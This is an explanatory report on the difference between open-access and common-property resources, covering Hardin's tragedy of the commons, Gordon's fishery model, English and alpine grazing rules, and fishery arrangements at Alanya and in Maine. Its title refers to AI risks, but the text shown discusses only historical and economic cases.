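# Which AI Risks Are Open-Access Problems and Which Are Common-Property Problems

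## How open access differs from common property

The terms "open access" and "common property" come from the study of shared resources such as pastures, forests and fisheries. Under open access, no one has the right or the power to keep others from using a resource. Common property is a resource held by a defined group that excludes outsiders and regulates what its own members take.

Whether a group can exclude outsiders determines who has to set limits on use. If it can, its members can set the limits themselves and will get the benefit. If nobody can be excluded, any limit that current users accept leaves more for newcomers to take, so an outside authority, such as a state or a treaty body, has to impose the limit on everyone.

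For some decades economists and ecologists used "common property" and "the commons" for open access as well as for common property itself. The best-known argument about shared resources depends on treating the two as the same.

### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) argued that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all", using the example of "a pasture open to all". A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it, but everyone who grazes there shares the loss of grass and the wear on the land. Because each herder bears only a fraction of the damage, each gains by adding one animal after another. Hardin allowed that war, poaching and disease might keep numbers down for centuries, but once they stop doing so, the herds grow until the pasture fails.

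Hardin's subject was human population growth. He used the pasture as an analogy, which he took from lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in 1833. Readers remembered the pasture and Hardin's two remedies but mostly forgot the rest. The remedies were to make the resource private, or to keep it public and have government ration its use.

Hardin's pasture is "open" in that its herders cannot turn away newcomers and have no rules among themselves. He presented this as a description of a commons, and a reader who doesn't know how villages managed grazing could easily accept it as one.

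### Property implies exclusion

In *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, the agricultural economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) objected to calling open-access resources common property. They defined property as a bundle of rights to use and transfer something. Under common property, a number of owners have equal standing to use a resource, though they need not take equal amounts, and they keep the right even if they leave it unused for a while. They cannot sell it, and their heirs become owners only by belonging to the group, such as a village or tribe. Everyone else has no right to use the resource unless the owners grant one, and Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued that the word "property" is meaningless without this exclusion.

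An unowned fishery on the high seas is not common property. Roman law distinguished *res nullius*, which no one owns, from *res communes*, which people own together, and Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop called economists' habit of describing unowned resources as common property "a self-contradiction". Fish in a country's territorial waters and fish on the high seas are much alike as a resource, since both move about and belong to no one until somebody lands them, but a state can make and enforce rules for the fish in its own waters.

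If "common property" includes the open ocean, every exhausted fishing ground counts as evidence against villages that share a forest, and dividing up the villagers' rights looks like the remedy. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop describe villages that did divide their forests. In parts of western Germany and Switzerland, when timber became profitable, some villages split their common forests into private woodlots and others left them whole. The woodlots were generally too small to manage well and deteriorated until governments stepped in. The undivided forests became the basis of municipal forests, some of them among the best examples of progressive forestry. This comparison covers only a few regions and lacks the controls one would want, and plot size explains much of the difference, but the result is the opposite of what the theory predicted.

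### The resource and the regime

The word "commons" also causes confusion because it can mean either a kind of resource, such as a pasture, or a way of governing it. *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990), a review of the evidence on Hardin's argument, separates the two meanings.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used the term "common-pool resource" for anything with two physical characteristics. The first is that it is difficult to exclude people from using it. Fencing off a shoal of fish, an aquifer or a large forest is expensive, and fencing off the global atmosphere is close to impossible. The second is that use is subtractable, meaning one person's use leaves less for others. When one farmer pumps more from an aquifer, the neighbours' pumping costs go up, and when one boat lands more fish, the other boats catch less for each hour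 at sea.

Both are needed. Chocolate cake is subtractable but easy to keep from other people, so Margaret McKean, in a table of types of good for the Food and Agriculture Organization, files it under private goods, while forests, pastures and fisheries go under common-pool goods. A public radio broadcast is the reverse case. Nobody can easily stop a listener from tuning in, but as the National Research Council's *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) points out, one more listener takes nothing from the rest. The trouble with public goods is getting people to pay for them, which is a different trouble from overuse. (Whether AI risks have both characteristics is something one has to check risk by risk.)

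The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Feeny and colleagues call the resource itself a "common-property resource" and a group's way of governing it "communal property". In *Private and Common Property Rights*, Ostrom (2000) prefers "common-pool resource" because the word "property" suggests that all such resources come with the same kind of ownership. This report uses "common-pool resource" for the resource and "common property" for what Feeny and colleagues call communal property.

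They distinguish four regimes under which people may hold a common-pool resource:

- **Open access.** There are no well-defined property rights, and use is free to everyone. Their examples are the global atmosphere and many offshore fisheries before the twentieth century.
- **Private property.** An individual or a corporation may exclude others and regulate use, and can usually sell that right. The state generally recognises and enforces it.
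- **Communal (common) property.** An identifiable community of users who depend on one another excludes outsiders and regulates its own members. Members often have equal rights and usually cannot sell them. The law may back the group, or the state may simply leave it alone.
- **State property.** Government decides who gets in and how much they take, and unlike the other holders it has coercive powers of its own.

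These property regimes are simplified categories. Japanese villages held forests and meadows in common and cropland privately, and many resources fall under two overlapping regimes.

A resource's legal status does not determine which regime it is under in practice. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 because it was alarmed by deforestation. Villagers lost control of nearby woods, but the government could not guard the trees, so people cut what they could before someone else did, and deforestation sped up. By Feeny and colleagues' account, nationalisation had turned common property into something close to open access, although the forests were legally state property. In 1976 the government began experimenting with giving rights back to communities.

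Private land ownership can fail in the same way. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the rule of capture to oil, which meant that oil belonged to whoever brought it up. People who owned land above a pool could keep others off the surface but could not stop their neighbours from drawing on the same pool. Each owner therefore had a reason to pump faster than the neighbours, which led to duplicated wells and less oil recovered overall.

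Ostrom sorts open access by cause. Sometimes the resource lies outside any state's territory, or nobody has successfully claimed it. Sometimes a government deliberately keeps it open, as Oregon and Washington did when they stopped salmon fishermen from limiting entry in the early twentieth century. And sometimes the resource has an owner who cannot keep others out, as in Nepal. Ostrom adds that many developing countries nationalised local forests and fisheries partly because they mistook common property for open access, and that nationalisation then created open access.

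So exclusion in practice is what separates open access from the other three. It is worth being exact about what its absence costs.

### What free entry does to income

The economist H. Scott Gordon worked this out fourteen years before Hardin. He had spent the summer of 1951 surveying the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where, as Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, recount from his papers, he found many more lobster traps and fishermen than before and no more lobster. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced what people called depletion or overexploitation to one fact, that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income left over after paying for the labour and equipment. (His title, of course, makes exactly the slip that Ciriacy-Wantrup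 and Bishop complained of. He listed common pasture as another example.)

A made-up pasture shows how the rent disappears. Suppose that with n animals on it, each animal earns its owner 80 − n after all costs, including the owner's time. Every extra animal lowers the income from each of the others by one. Total income is n × (80 − n), which peaks at 40 × 40 = 1,600 with 40 animals.

Under open access, anyone can add an animal to the pasture, and newcomers do so as long as an animal earns more than zero. When there are 40 animals, a new one earns 39. When there are 70, it earns 9. Entry stops only at 80, where each animal earns nothing and total income is zero, although the pasture feeds twice as many animals as it did when total income was highest. Newcomers respond to the average income per animal. Nobody has a reason to consider the marginal effect, which is the change in total income from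 adding one more animal and is negative after the fortieth.

A closed group that doesn't limit how many animals each member keeps does better than this, but still not well. Suppose only ten herders may use the pasture. A herder who owns x animals gains 80 − n by adding one more, but loses 1 on each of the x they already own. The herder therefore stops adding animals when x = 80 − n. If all ten keep the same number, n is 10x, so x = 80/11, or a little over seven, and together they keep about 73 animals.

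| Who decides | Animals | Income per animal | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single limit for the whole pasture | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Two herders choosing separately | about 53 | about 27 | about 1,422 |
| Ten herders choosing separately | about 73 | about 7 | about 529 |
| Free entry | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The two-herder row relates to Karpoff's (2021) point in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* that competition between as few as two users is enough to waste part of a resource's value. More users make the waste worse.

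The table also shows why exclusion and limits on members are separate requirements. If the ten herders keep outsiders out but don't limit their own animals, they earn 529 in total, a third of what the pasture could yield. If they limit themselves to four animals each but don't keep outsiders out, each animal earns 40 at first. This attracts outsiders, who bring 40 more animals, and the herders' animals then earn nothing. Karpoff draws the same lesson from Gordon and from Anthony Scott, who extended Gordon's model in 1955. In Karpoff's account, a fisher who holds back in an open fishery makes a noble but useless sacrifice. Ostrom uses the term "claimants" for users who may enter, take and make rules about taking, but who cannot decide who else comes in.

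Even when a fence keeps outsiders out, each herder can gain by breaking the agreement. A herder with four animals earns 160. Adding a fifth while the others keep four raises that to 5 × 39 = 195, a gain of 35, but reduces the other nine herders' combined earnings by 36, so the group's total falls by 1. Nothing in the example so far prevents a herder from keeping 22 animals, which would earn that herder 484 and cut everyone else's earnings from 160 to 88 each.

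Gordon's own model applies the same structure to a fishery, and Parent and colleagues set out its equations. The fish population P falls as the catch L rises, P = a − bL. The catch depends on fishing effort E and the fish population, L = cEP. Cost is proportional to effort, C = qE, and net income is R = L − C, with each unit of catch worth one unit of money. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a catch of acE/(1 + bcE), which rises with effort but by less and less. Under free entry, boats keep coming until R = 0. At that point cEP = qE, so the fish population settles at q/c. Free entry draws in √(ac/q) + 1 times the effort that maximizes net income, which is more than double for any fishery worth fishing.

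In Gordon's model, free entry destroys the income from fishing, but the fish survive. How many remain depends on the cost of fishing, so cheaper boats mean fewer fish. In Hardin's account, the pasture itself is ruined. Karpoff emphasizes this difference and the difference in cause. Hardin attributes the problem to free individuals and growing numbers pressing on a fixed carrying capacity, while Gordon attributes it to rights that exclude nobody.

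In Gordon's model, the income falls to zero only if the users are alike. Later economists showed that users who fish at a lower cost than others keep some of it. Exclusion does not guarantee conservation either. Feeny and colleagues cite Colin Clark's 1973 calculation for the Antarctic blue whale, whose stock can yield at most about 5% a year. A sole owner with perfectly secure rights who wanted a higher return would do best financially to kill the whales and invest the money.

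### What Hardin's conclusion needs

Feeny and colleagues found four assumptions behind Hardin's claim that ruin is unavoidable: the resource is open-access, nothing restrains individual behaviour, demand exceeds supply, and the users cannot change the rules. For actual shared resources, at least one of these assumptions often does not hold.

Without open access, total income from the invented pasture falls no lower than 529. If a rule or fear of the neighbours restrains individual herders, a herder may never add a fifth animal. If the district has only 30 animals, there is no problem, because below 40 every extra animal adds to total income. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop call a resource in that state ubiquitous, as air was until there was enough smoke to foul it.

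The last assumption, that Hardin's herders never meet to agree on a limit, seems the least plausible for a real village. Ten herders choosing separately earn about 53 each, while ten who keep to 40 animals in total earn 160 each. People who could triple their income by agreeing on a number have a strong reason to meet.

Hardin's remedy in 1968 was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He illustrated it with bank robbery. A person might like to rob banks but doesn't want others to, so people join in passing laws against it. Feeny and colleagues observe that the phrase also fits a village policing its own grazing, although Hardin seems to have had in mind the state under representative government.

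Hardin later narrowed his claim. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he wrote that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". He said that he and Lloyd had analysed only those commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. In an entry for the online economics library Econlib, he made the same restriction, writing that "an unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. With this restriction, his argument is about open access, and the evidence Feeny and colleagues gathered on open access largely supports it. Their examples include open-ocean whales and the American bison.

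Hardin's concession was limited, though. In the same 1998 essay he defined a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, and said that either might work or fail. His definition leaves out users who own a resource together and govern it themselves. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, identify two conceptual mistakes in the original essay, which treated open access as if it were the commons and a resource as if it were a form of governance. The adjective "unmanaged" corrects the first mistake but does little for the second, because Hardin still went straight from the kind of resource to a choice between two owners.

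Feeny and colleagues retold Hardin's fable with the herders as the pasture's owners. The herds grow, as in the original, and yields fall for several years. Then the herders meet to find ways to control who enters the pasture, and they agree on rules, perhaps including a stint, which is a fixed number of animals for each herder. Feeny and colleagues wrote that communities usually did regulate the medieval English commons, "sometimes effectively, sometimes not".

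## What happened on shared grazing land

Hardin took his example from village grazing. For centuries, local courts in English villages recorded who had put too many sheep on the common and what fines they paid, so readers can compare his invented pasture with real ones.

### Who could use an English common

Common land in England usually had an owner, the lord of the manor. It was common because other people held rights over it, mostly to graze animals and in some places to cut peat or gorse for fuel. *Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) describes three main types. The common or waste was permanent rough grazing. Farmers grew crops on private strips in the common fields, but after the harvest and in fallow years anyone with common rights could graze livestock there. People with common rights could also graze animals on the common meadows once the owners had taken their hay.

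A household had grazing rights if it held land in the common fields or lived in a house with grazing rights attached. In 1798, Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 such houses, each with the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64% of the men in the village but only 13–18% of the tenants of these houses. Farmers rented 69% of the houses, and some held as many as five. Shaw-Taylor found much the same in other villages and concluded that 85% of agricultural labourers at the end of the eighteenth century had no access to common land.

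That estimate comes from the south-east Midlands, late in the history of the commons. Healey, in *Co-operation and conflict*, a study of the years 1500 to 1700, thinks that where commons survived most people probably had some form of access, though perhaps not to the lucrative grazing. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if many households could gather fuel but few could keep a cow. Living in a place was a weak claim to common rights, and in 1607 the judges in Gateward's Case set a precedent against rights based on residence alone.

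Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, used charity-owned land as a sample of the whole country. They estimate that 27% of England was common in 1600 and that most of this was stinted, which shut out people without formal property rights. Waste that the landless poor could use made up 4% of England, about a seventh of the common land, and most of it was low-quality land. For 1500, Clark and Clark tentatively estimate that one-third of all land was common, while Shaw-Taylor gives perhaps half. Historians disagree less about whether strangers could use it. Buck (1985), in *No Tragedy on the Commons*, also describes the English common as closed to the general public and available only to people who had inherited or received a right.

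The idea that common land was open to everyone has persisted. A 2022 University of Oxford teaching case, *Enclosing the English Commons*, introduces common land as land where "anybody could grow food, graze cattle, sleep, eat and revel", but explains a few pages later that people often had to own land locally to use it.

### How villages limited the animals

In the invented pasture example, ten herders who keep strangers out but don't limit their own grazing still lose two-thirds of what the pasture could earn. English villages limited when their members could graze animals and how many they could graze.

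The dates are easiest to see at Laxton in Nottinghamshire, where farmers still work open fields. According to the University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land*, the church bell rang when the harvest was over, and villagers with strips in the fields could then graze their animals on the wheat stubble. On 15 October the animals moved to the other harvested field so that ploughing could start. Cows and horses left that field for their winter barns on 23 November. The sheep stayed until the following October, manuring the ground while it lay fallow. In 1663 the manor court fined one man 1 shilling and 6 pence for letting his animals in before the corn was cleared, without the village officer's consent.

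To limit the number of animals, many medieval manors used a rule called "levancy and couchancy". Commoners could put out in summer only as many animals as they could feed through the winter from their own holdings. Nobody had to measure the pasture to apply it. A dealer could not buy a flock in spring, fatten it on the common and sell it in autumn, because the dealer had no hay in the village. Healey notes that the rule worked best together with a ban on bringing in hay from elsewhere, since a large grazier with land in several manors could otherwise get round it.

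The winter-feed rule can fail because it limits animals by the supply of hay, which may have little to do with the supply of summer grass. If the farms around the invented pasture can winter 40 animals, the rule holds the herd at the most profitable size. If better farming lets them winter 70, the rule allows 70, and total income falls from 1,600 to 700. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that on European commons where more intensive agriculture increased the supply of winter feed, commoners switched to fixed quotas, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese each.

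Feeny and colleagues include these quotas, called stints, in their retelling of Hardin's fable. Stints were seldom equal. Shaw-Taylor writes that a cottage commonly came with the right to graze two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, while a farmer's stint grew with the farm, for example one cow for every 30 acres in the open fields.

Healey uses a 1591 survey of 29 southern manors of the Duchy of Lancaster, which gives some idea of how common stints were. Stints were the only system in 21 manors, and three more stinted sheep but not cattle. The other five had no numerical limit, and all were forest manors, where commons tended to be larger. A limit is worth the trouble only if an extra animal leaves less grazing for the others, and on a large enough common it may not. These five were therefore not necessarily the most likely to fail, although Hardin's theory implies they were.

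But scarcity was only one reason for stints. Winchester and Straughton (2010), in *Stints and sustainability*, trace some in the northern uplands to private forest pastures whose owners had charged for grazing. They also found that once a right was defined as a number of sheep, its holder could sell it separately from the farm it had belonged to, which the villagers may not have wanted. Rights that people had held only as members of the group, which is common property in the strict sense, were becoming more like shares.

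### Officers, juries and fines

The lord called the manor court and his steward presided, but a jury of tenants decided the cases and made the rules. Some juries drew up "pain lists" of by-laws with the penalty for breaking each one, according to *Managing Communal Resources* (2022), a chapter on how British commons were run. Few of these lists survive, and most courts probably relied on people's memory of local custom.

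Tenants also appointed officers, usually for a year, to count the animals. Nettleton in Wiltshire had two "sheeptellers", and Troutbeck in Westmorland had "grasstellers". The court at Castlerigg and Derwentwater in Cumberland, which was unusually elaborate and also ran a market, filled about 22 offices a year in the late sixteenth century. Officers reported offenders to the jury, which usually fined them.

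In 1667 the court at Laxton fined a man 5 shillings for breaking the winter-feed rule by keeping more sheep in summer than he maintained in winter. In 1682 another man paid 3 shillings and 4 pence for tethering more horses than he had rights for. Courts also punished contempt, sometimes more heavily than overgrazing. One in Cumberland fined a man 10 shillings for offences that included keeping his hat on.

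Enforcement could turn violent. In 1621 the overseers of the fields at Broughton Gifford in Wiltshire reported that William Harding had refused to account for his sheep and had violently resisted the overseers. They drove the sheep to the pound by force.

Manor courts had the least success with people from other manors, who had no reason to respect them. In a 1560s dispute between Southam and Bishop's Cleeve in the Cotswolds, the two sides sued each other in two royal courts, one of which passed the case to the county judges. Healey finds that central courts increasingly settled such disputes in this period. So villages governed their own members but relied on the state when two groups claimed the same grass.

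It is hard to tell how well this regulation worked. A fine in a court roll is evidence both that somebody broke a rule and that somebody enforced it, while a roll without fines could mean that villagers obeyed the rules or that officers neglected to enforce them. Healey says historians cannot be certain, but takes the long survival of many commons as a sign that regulation could succeed.

### The alpine pastures

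The best-known case outside England is Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais, where the anthropologist Robert Netting began fieldwork in the 1970s. Netting (1993), in *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity*, reports that its summer pastures have had written rules since 1483. Only citizens may send livestock there. The rules limit how many animals each member can graze, and members owe labour every year to maintain the pasture. Netting claimed more broadly that European community grazing lands "were never open access" and lasted for centuries without apparent degradation.

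Törbel matters so much, for a single village, because Netting's study of it strongly influenced Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Haller, Gerber and colleagues, who studied five alpine regions of Switzerland in *Ostrom's legacy of robustness and the 'Swiss commons lab'*, object that the case became too convenient a story, in which cooperation seems to have come from nowhere. They ask who had the power to write the rules and whom the rules left out. They also argue that communal management of Swiss pastures and forests could no longer continue without state subsidies. The danger now is nearly the reverse of the overgrazing Hardin described, because the land earns too little to repay the work of looking after it.

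Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, communities in the Italian Alps wrote charters called *Carte di Regola* for their pastures and forests. Monitoring a shared pasture takes effort and benefits everyone, whether or not they help, so each user would rather leave it to the others. To deal with this, the charters let any user inspect another at the inspector's own expense. An inspector who found a violation kept the fixed fine that the offender paid.

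Casari and Plott (2003) tested a version of this rule in the laboratory in *Decentralized management of common property resources*. The working paper on these experiments, *Keeping an Eye on Your Neighbors* (2000), describes the procedure. Participants first chose privately how heavily to use a shared resource. They then saw the group's total and could pay to inspect particular people. An inspected person who had used more than a publicly known amount paid a fine to the inspector. Efficiency, the share of possible group income actually earned, was much higher than in groups without the rule. It stayed below 100% but rose as the sanctions got stronger.

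The invented pasture shows why purely self-interested users would leave some cheating in place. Say ten herders have agreed on four animals each, an inspection costs 10 and the fine is 100. A fifth animal earns its owner an extra 35, so the owner is better off obeying if the chance of a fine is above 35%. But an inspection is worth making only if the chance of finding a violation is above 10%. Once fewer than one herder in ten is cheating, nobody gains by checking, and cheating becomes attractive again. Doubling the fine to 200 lowers that threshold to one in twenty, but no fine can lower it to zero.

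Without the rule, participants overused the resource even more than the standard model of selfish players predicts, but with it they held back more than predicted. Casari and Plott got a better fit by assuming that people differ and that some care about what others earn, including some who enjoy seeing others lose. Spite can account for both results. A spiteful user overgrazes partly because it hurts the neighbours and, when allowed to fine them, inspects them more often than is profitable, which makes cheating riskier for everyone.

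Spite may not be needed to explain the pattern, though. In a later part of the same research, *Understanding an Economic Dilemma*, Casari (2002) simulated selfish players with limited ability to plan ahead, and these simulations also reproduced most of it. Under either explanation, the experiment supports the monitoring rule itself, but it cannot show how often villagers used the rule or how well it survived a feud.

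Casari also asked why villages adopted written law when neighbours who met every day for life could punish cheats informally. He concluded from the charters that repeated dealings needed the support of some legal arrangements, and that under certain conditions the gain in efficiency justified the cost of setting these up.

### Whom the rules served

Rules that protect the grass can still be unfair, and they often benefited the people who wrote them. In England, the jurors who made the rules were probably mainly established tenants, with some bias towards those who held more land. In 1542 Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire limited its cottagers to two cattle, a mare and a calf each, and in the same decade Millom in Cumberland barred lodgers and squatters from the common altogether. Healey suspects that cottagers in some places were gradually "stinted out".

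The rich also put pressure on the commons. Wealthy farmers bought cottages to get the common rights that came with them. Bausley, on the Welsh border, responded in 1670 by banning animals that did not really belong to the commoner or had not spent the previous winter in the manor. Rebels in the East Anglian rising of 1549 demanded that lords stop using the commons.

Casari and Lisciandra followed inheritance rules for collective land in hundreds of villages in the Italian Alps over six centuries and found that women steadily lost their rights. They argue that villagers were protecting the wealth of insiders. In Gordon's model, a shared resource keeps its value only if newcomers are kept out. In these villages, the rules that kept newcomers out also disinherited daughters.

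This has led some historians to doubt that commons lasted because they worked well. In *… a great hurt to many, and of advantage to very few*, French presents the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie's alternative explanation, that an institution can survive for centuries because it gives the people who run the village a large share of the output, even if the total is small. French also draws on Maïka De Keyzer's comparison of three regions with similar light soils. In the Campine, in the southern Netherlands, interests were balanced and access stayed broad. In Schleswig-Holstein, a small peasant elite rewrote the rules to restrict or exclude labourers and smallholders. In Norfolk, after the Black Death, the lords turned a communal grazing system to their own advantage without changing its rules.

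French's own evidence is from English towns, about 170 of which had common land. In the larger boroughs, the right to use it belonged to the freemen. They became a shrinking minority of householders while defending their grazing as a right of the whole town. Reform in the 1830s gave more people a say in town government, and the freemen soon lost the privilege, for reasons that had little to do with the condition of the pasture.

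### Why the commons were enclosed

Enclosure abolished common rights and turned land into separate private holdings. Some of it happened by local agreement, but from the eighteenth century most went through Parliament, which passed around 4,000 enclosure acts between 1760 and 1870. If Hardin's account fitted England, one would expect villages to have enclosed their land because the pastures were failing.

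Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop deny this: "Overgrazing was not a cause." They point to the profits that lords could make from wool, and later to new crops planted in fields where animals had once grazed on stubble and fallow. Some motives were not agricultural. The Oxford case describes Viscount Bolingbroke's attempt to enclose King's Sedgemoor in Somerset to pay off gambling debts, apparently with a friend chairing the committee that examined the request.

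The denial is probably too sweeping. Buck, who defends the commons as a policy that succeeded in its time, lists widespread abuse of the rules among the causes of their decline, alongside land reform and the industrial revolution. Healey thinks poor management, under pressure from a growing population and commercial farming, may have contributed to that decline. At Walton-on-Thames a former servant testified in 1611 that quarrels among people who kept cattle on a common pasture were part of the reason for enclosing it. Some commons were therefore in trouble before they were enclosed, although this evidence does not amount to the ruin Hardin described.

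A better argument for enclosure is that shared land, even when well kept, produced less than it could have. Everyone had to finish harvesting before the animals came in to graze, so a farmer who tried turnips or clover on a different schedule risked losing them to the neighbours' cows. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, used a feature of the parliamentary process to separate the effect of enclosure from the traits of the parishes that sought it. They found that enclosure led to significantly higher crop yields and more unequal landholding. They take this as evidence against the view that village self-government used land efficiently.

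It is good evidence on that question, and defenders of the commons should concede the point, but it doesn't bear much on Hardin's question. A pasture can feed the same number of sheep for 400 years and still be a poor use of the land. Feeny and colleagues judge success by whether a resource lasts, but they say that lasting use need not be the best use economically.

Not everyone shared in the gain. Acts at first needed the consent of four-fifths of those with an interest, later three-quarters, and committees often accepted less. Small owners got compensation, but often in plots too small to justify the cost of the surveying and fencing that the law required, and many sold up. Shaw-Taylor points out that labourers who had never had common rights lost nothing. Poor households that had used the common without a formal right lost access to it without compensation.

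### Grazing without a gate

Much of the western United States was closer to Hardin's pasture than any English village was. Outside the national forests, a stock owner could graze unclaimed public land without a permit or fee until 1934. After Congress banned fences on public land in 1885, ranchers had no lawful way to keep others out. If one rancher left grass uneaten, the next herd to come through could eat it. The Taylor Grazing Act of 1934, which Congress passed to stop overgrazing and soil damage, divided the land into grazing districts and introduced permits, with preference for people who owned land or water nearby.

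The permits resembled the limits set by English juries. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop note that federal agencies allocated the permits according to the feed a rancher had at home and the forage on the range. But a government office set the number of animals, and ranchers could lobby it. Hardin complained in 1968 that cattlemen who leased this land kept pressing to graze more animals than it could bear, which he saw as a failure to understand the commons. CCRI's *The real 'tragedy of the commons'*, an essay from an English rural research institute, replies that a landlord who gives in to the tenants is an example of weak state control. That seems right, and it means that closing the range solved only part of the problem, because the agencies also had to resist pressure to raise the limits.

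David Sneath's *State Policy and Pasture Degradation in Inner Asia* (1998) uses satellite images to compare similar grassland under three governments, in the region where Mongolia, China and Russia meet. About three-quarters of the pasture was degraded on the Russian side and more than a third on the Chinese side, but only about a tenth in Mongolia. Groups of Mongolian herders had kept moving their animals between seasonal pastures. Russia and China had settled herders in permanent collectives, and China later divided pasture among households.

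These figures are evidence against the idea that only the state or the market can look after grassland. People often cite them as showing that common property works better than either, but Mongolia had state collectives of its own for decades, and none of the three countries had open access. Sneath found that the distance herds moved predicted the damage better than the number of animals did. A group can arrange such movement more easily than a household with one fenced plot, but so, in principle, can a state.

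Nepal's forests show more directly what happens when a group loses the power to exclude others. Felling sped up there after nationalisation ended village control. Feeny and colleagues report that people in Niger and Thailand also often treated state forests as open to all. In the 1980s, some farmers in Niger began to claim the trees on their own fields, although the trees legally belonged to the state.

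In cases like these, the forest might have shrunk anyway as the population grew. The hunting and fishing lands of Indigenous communities around James Bay in Canada are closer to a controlled test, because the communal system there collapsed when outsiders moved in and recovered once the communities could exclude them again. According to Feeny and colleagues, this has happened at least twice since the nineteenth century.

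## What happened in shared fisheries

Fisheries are harder to guard than pastures. A village could send an officer to count the sheep on its common, but fish move unseen, and a boat offshore may have no witnesses. Some fishing communities keep outsiders away anyway, others rely on a state to do it, and nobody has the authority to do it on the high seas. A fishery's fate depends a good deal on how well someone can keep outsiders away, but Canada kept them away from its cod and the stock still collapsed.

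### Taking turns at Alanya

In the late 1970s about 100 fishermen worked 45 small boats at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem* (Berkes 1986) made their fishing arrangement well known, and SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case summary from Arizona State University, describes it. Migrating fish pass the town along narrow paths, so some fishing spots are much better than others. As the number of net fishermen grew after 1960, they crowded the good spots and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. This led to quarrels, which the fishermen took about 15 years to find a way to end.

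Each September, everyone who wants to net the migrating fish meets in a coffee house. A master fisherman lists the people and the named fishing sites, which are spaced so that one net does not block the next. The fishermen draw lots for their starting places. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, when the fish turn back, and then one site west every day. If there are more boats than sites, some fishermen draw blanks and mend their nets or go longlining until their turn comes. In 1983 there were 37 boats and 34 sites, so over 37 days a boat would fish every site once and sit out three days.

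Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, uses game theory to explain why such lotteries last. Take two boats and two sites, with invented numbers. A boat alone at the good site earns 10, and a boat alone at the poor site earns 4. If both go to the good site, their nets interfere and each earns 3. If both go to the poor one, each earns 1. Once the lottery has sent one boat to each site, the boat at the poor site would drop from 4 to 3 by intruding, so it stays where it is. The boats swap the next day and average 7. Without a lottery, each skipper has to guess what the other will do. If both guess in the same way, each tries the good site nine times out of ten, and they average 3.7. (Or one of them gets the good site every day, which is the sort of thing people fight about.)

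This works only if the poor site earns enough to keep its boat there. If it earned 2, the boat would gain by intruding on a good site, and a skipper whose draw is worth nothing would gain even more. So Alanya also needed penalties. Violators faced social pressure, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. Intruders were easy to detect because the person whose turn it was at a good site was there to see them. In the Italian Alps, by contrast, a villager had to pay to inspect a neighbour.

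The state played a small role. The fishermen left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes, but it had no legal force. Only half of the fishermen belonged to the cooperative that ran the lottery. Anyone could fish in the bay, but only people who signed up could use the best sites. Newcomers learned the sites' names by working as crew.

The rules at Alanya divided up fishing spots but did not limit the catch, so the case is good evidence that a small group can stop a wasteful fight and weaker evidence that it can conserve fish. SES Library credits the group's own restraint for a fall in the number of boats from 45 to 37 by 1983, but the number had risen to 40 by 1985. Its compilers have not found any later account of the fishery.

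### Lobster territories in Maine

In Maine, the lobstermen of each harbour have gone further and claimed a stretch of the sea floor as their own, though for most of the fishery's history a state licence gave them no such right. The anthropologist James Acheson, who wrote *The Lobster Gangs of Maine*, summed up the rule on the island of Matinicus for Soundings' *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict*: "if you want to fish here you have to live on the island."

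An outsider who sets traps there gets a warning. If that fails, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory* describes, the islanders cut the lines between the traps and their buoys, which makes the traps nearly impossible to recover. Cutting the lines is a crime, and David Dow of the University of Maine's Lobster Institute told the Bangor Daily News that anyone caught interfering with another person's gear automatically loses their licence for three years. But the police rarely have evidence, because boats work far apart and fog or a few hundred yards of water can hide almost any tampering.

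Exclusion can turn dangerous when no court oversees it. Bangor Daily News' *Tensions simmer as lobster season nears* (2010) reports that vandals had scuttled three boats at Owls Head the previous August. Fishermen there blamed low earnings, high bait prices and too many lobstermen. Acheson dismissed the economic explanation and thought people were enforcing their informal rules. Both could be right, since a poor season gives people more reason to defend their territory. Whatever the cause, a newcomer with a valid licence had nobody to appeal to. By contrast, the overseers who drove William Harding's sheep to the pound in 1621 had the backing of a manor court.

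In 1995, *An Act to Establish a Management Framework for the Lobster Fishery* (Maine Legislature, 1995) gave lobstermen a legal way to make some of these rules. *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law* (Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson, 2000) follows the law's first five years. The law led to seven zones, each with a council elected by licence holders. A council can propose limits on traps per person, traps per line and fishing hours. If two-thirds of the zone's licence holders agree and the state's commissioner finds the rule reasonable, it becomes a regulation that wardens enforce.

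Seventeen successive Maine legislatures had considered statewide limits on lobster traps since 1956. Nearly everyone wanted a limit, but 600 traps was a lot in the east of the state, while some men in Casco Bay used more than 1,800. The state then let each of its seven lobster zones choose its own limit, and by the summer of 1998 all of them had set limits of 600 or 800 traps.

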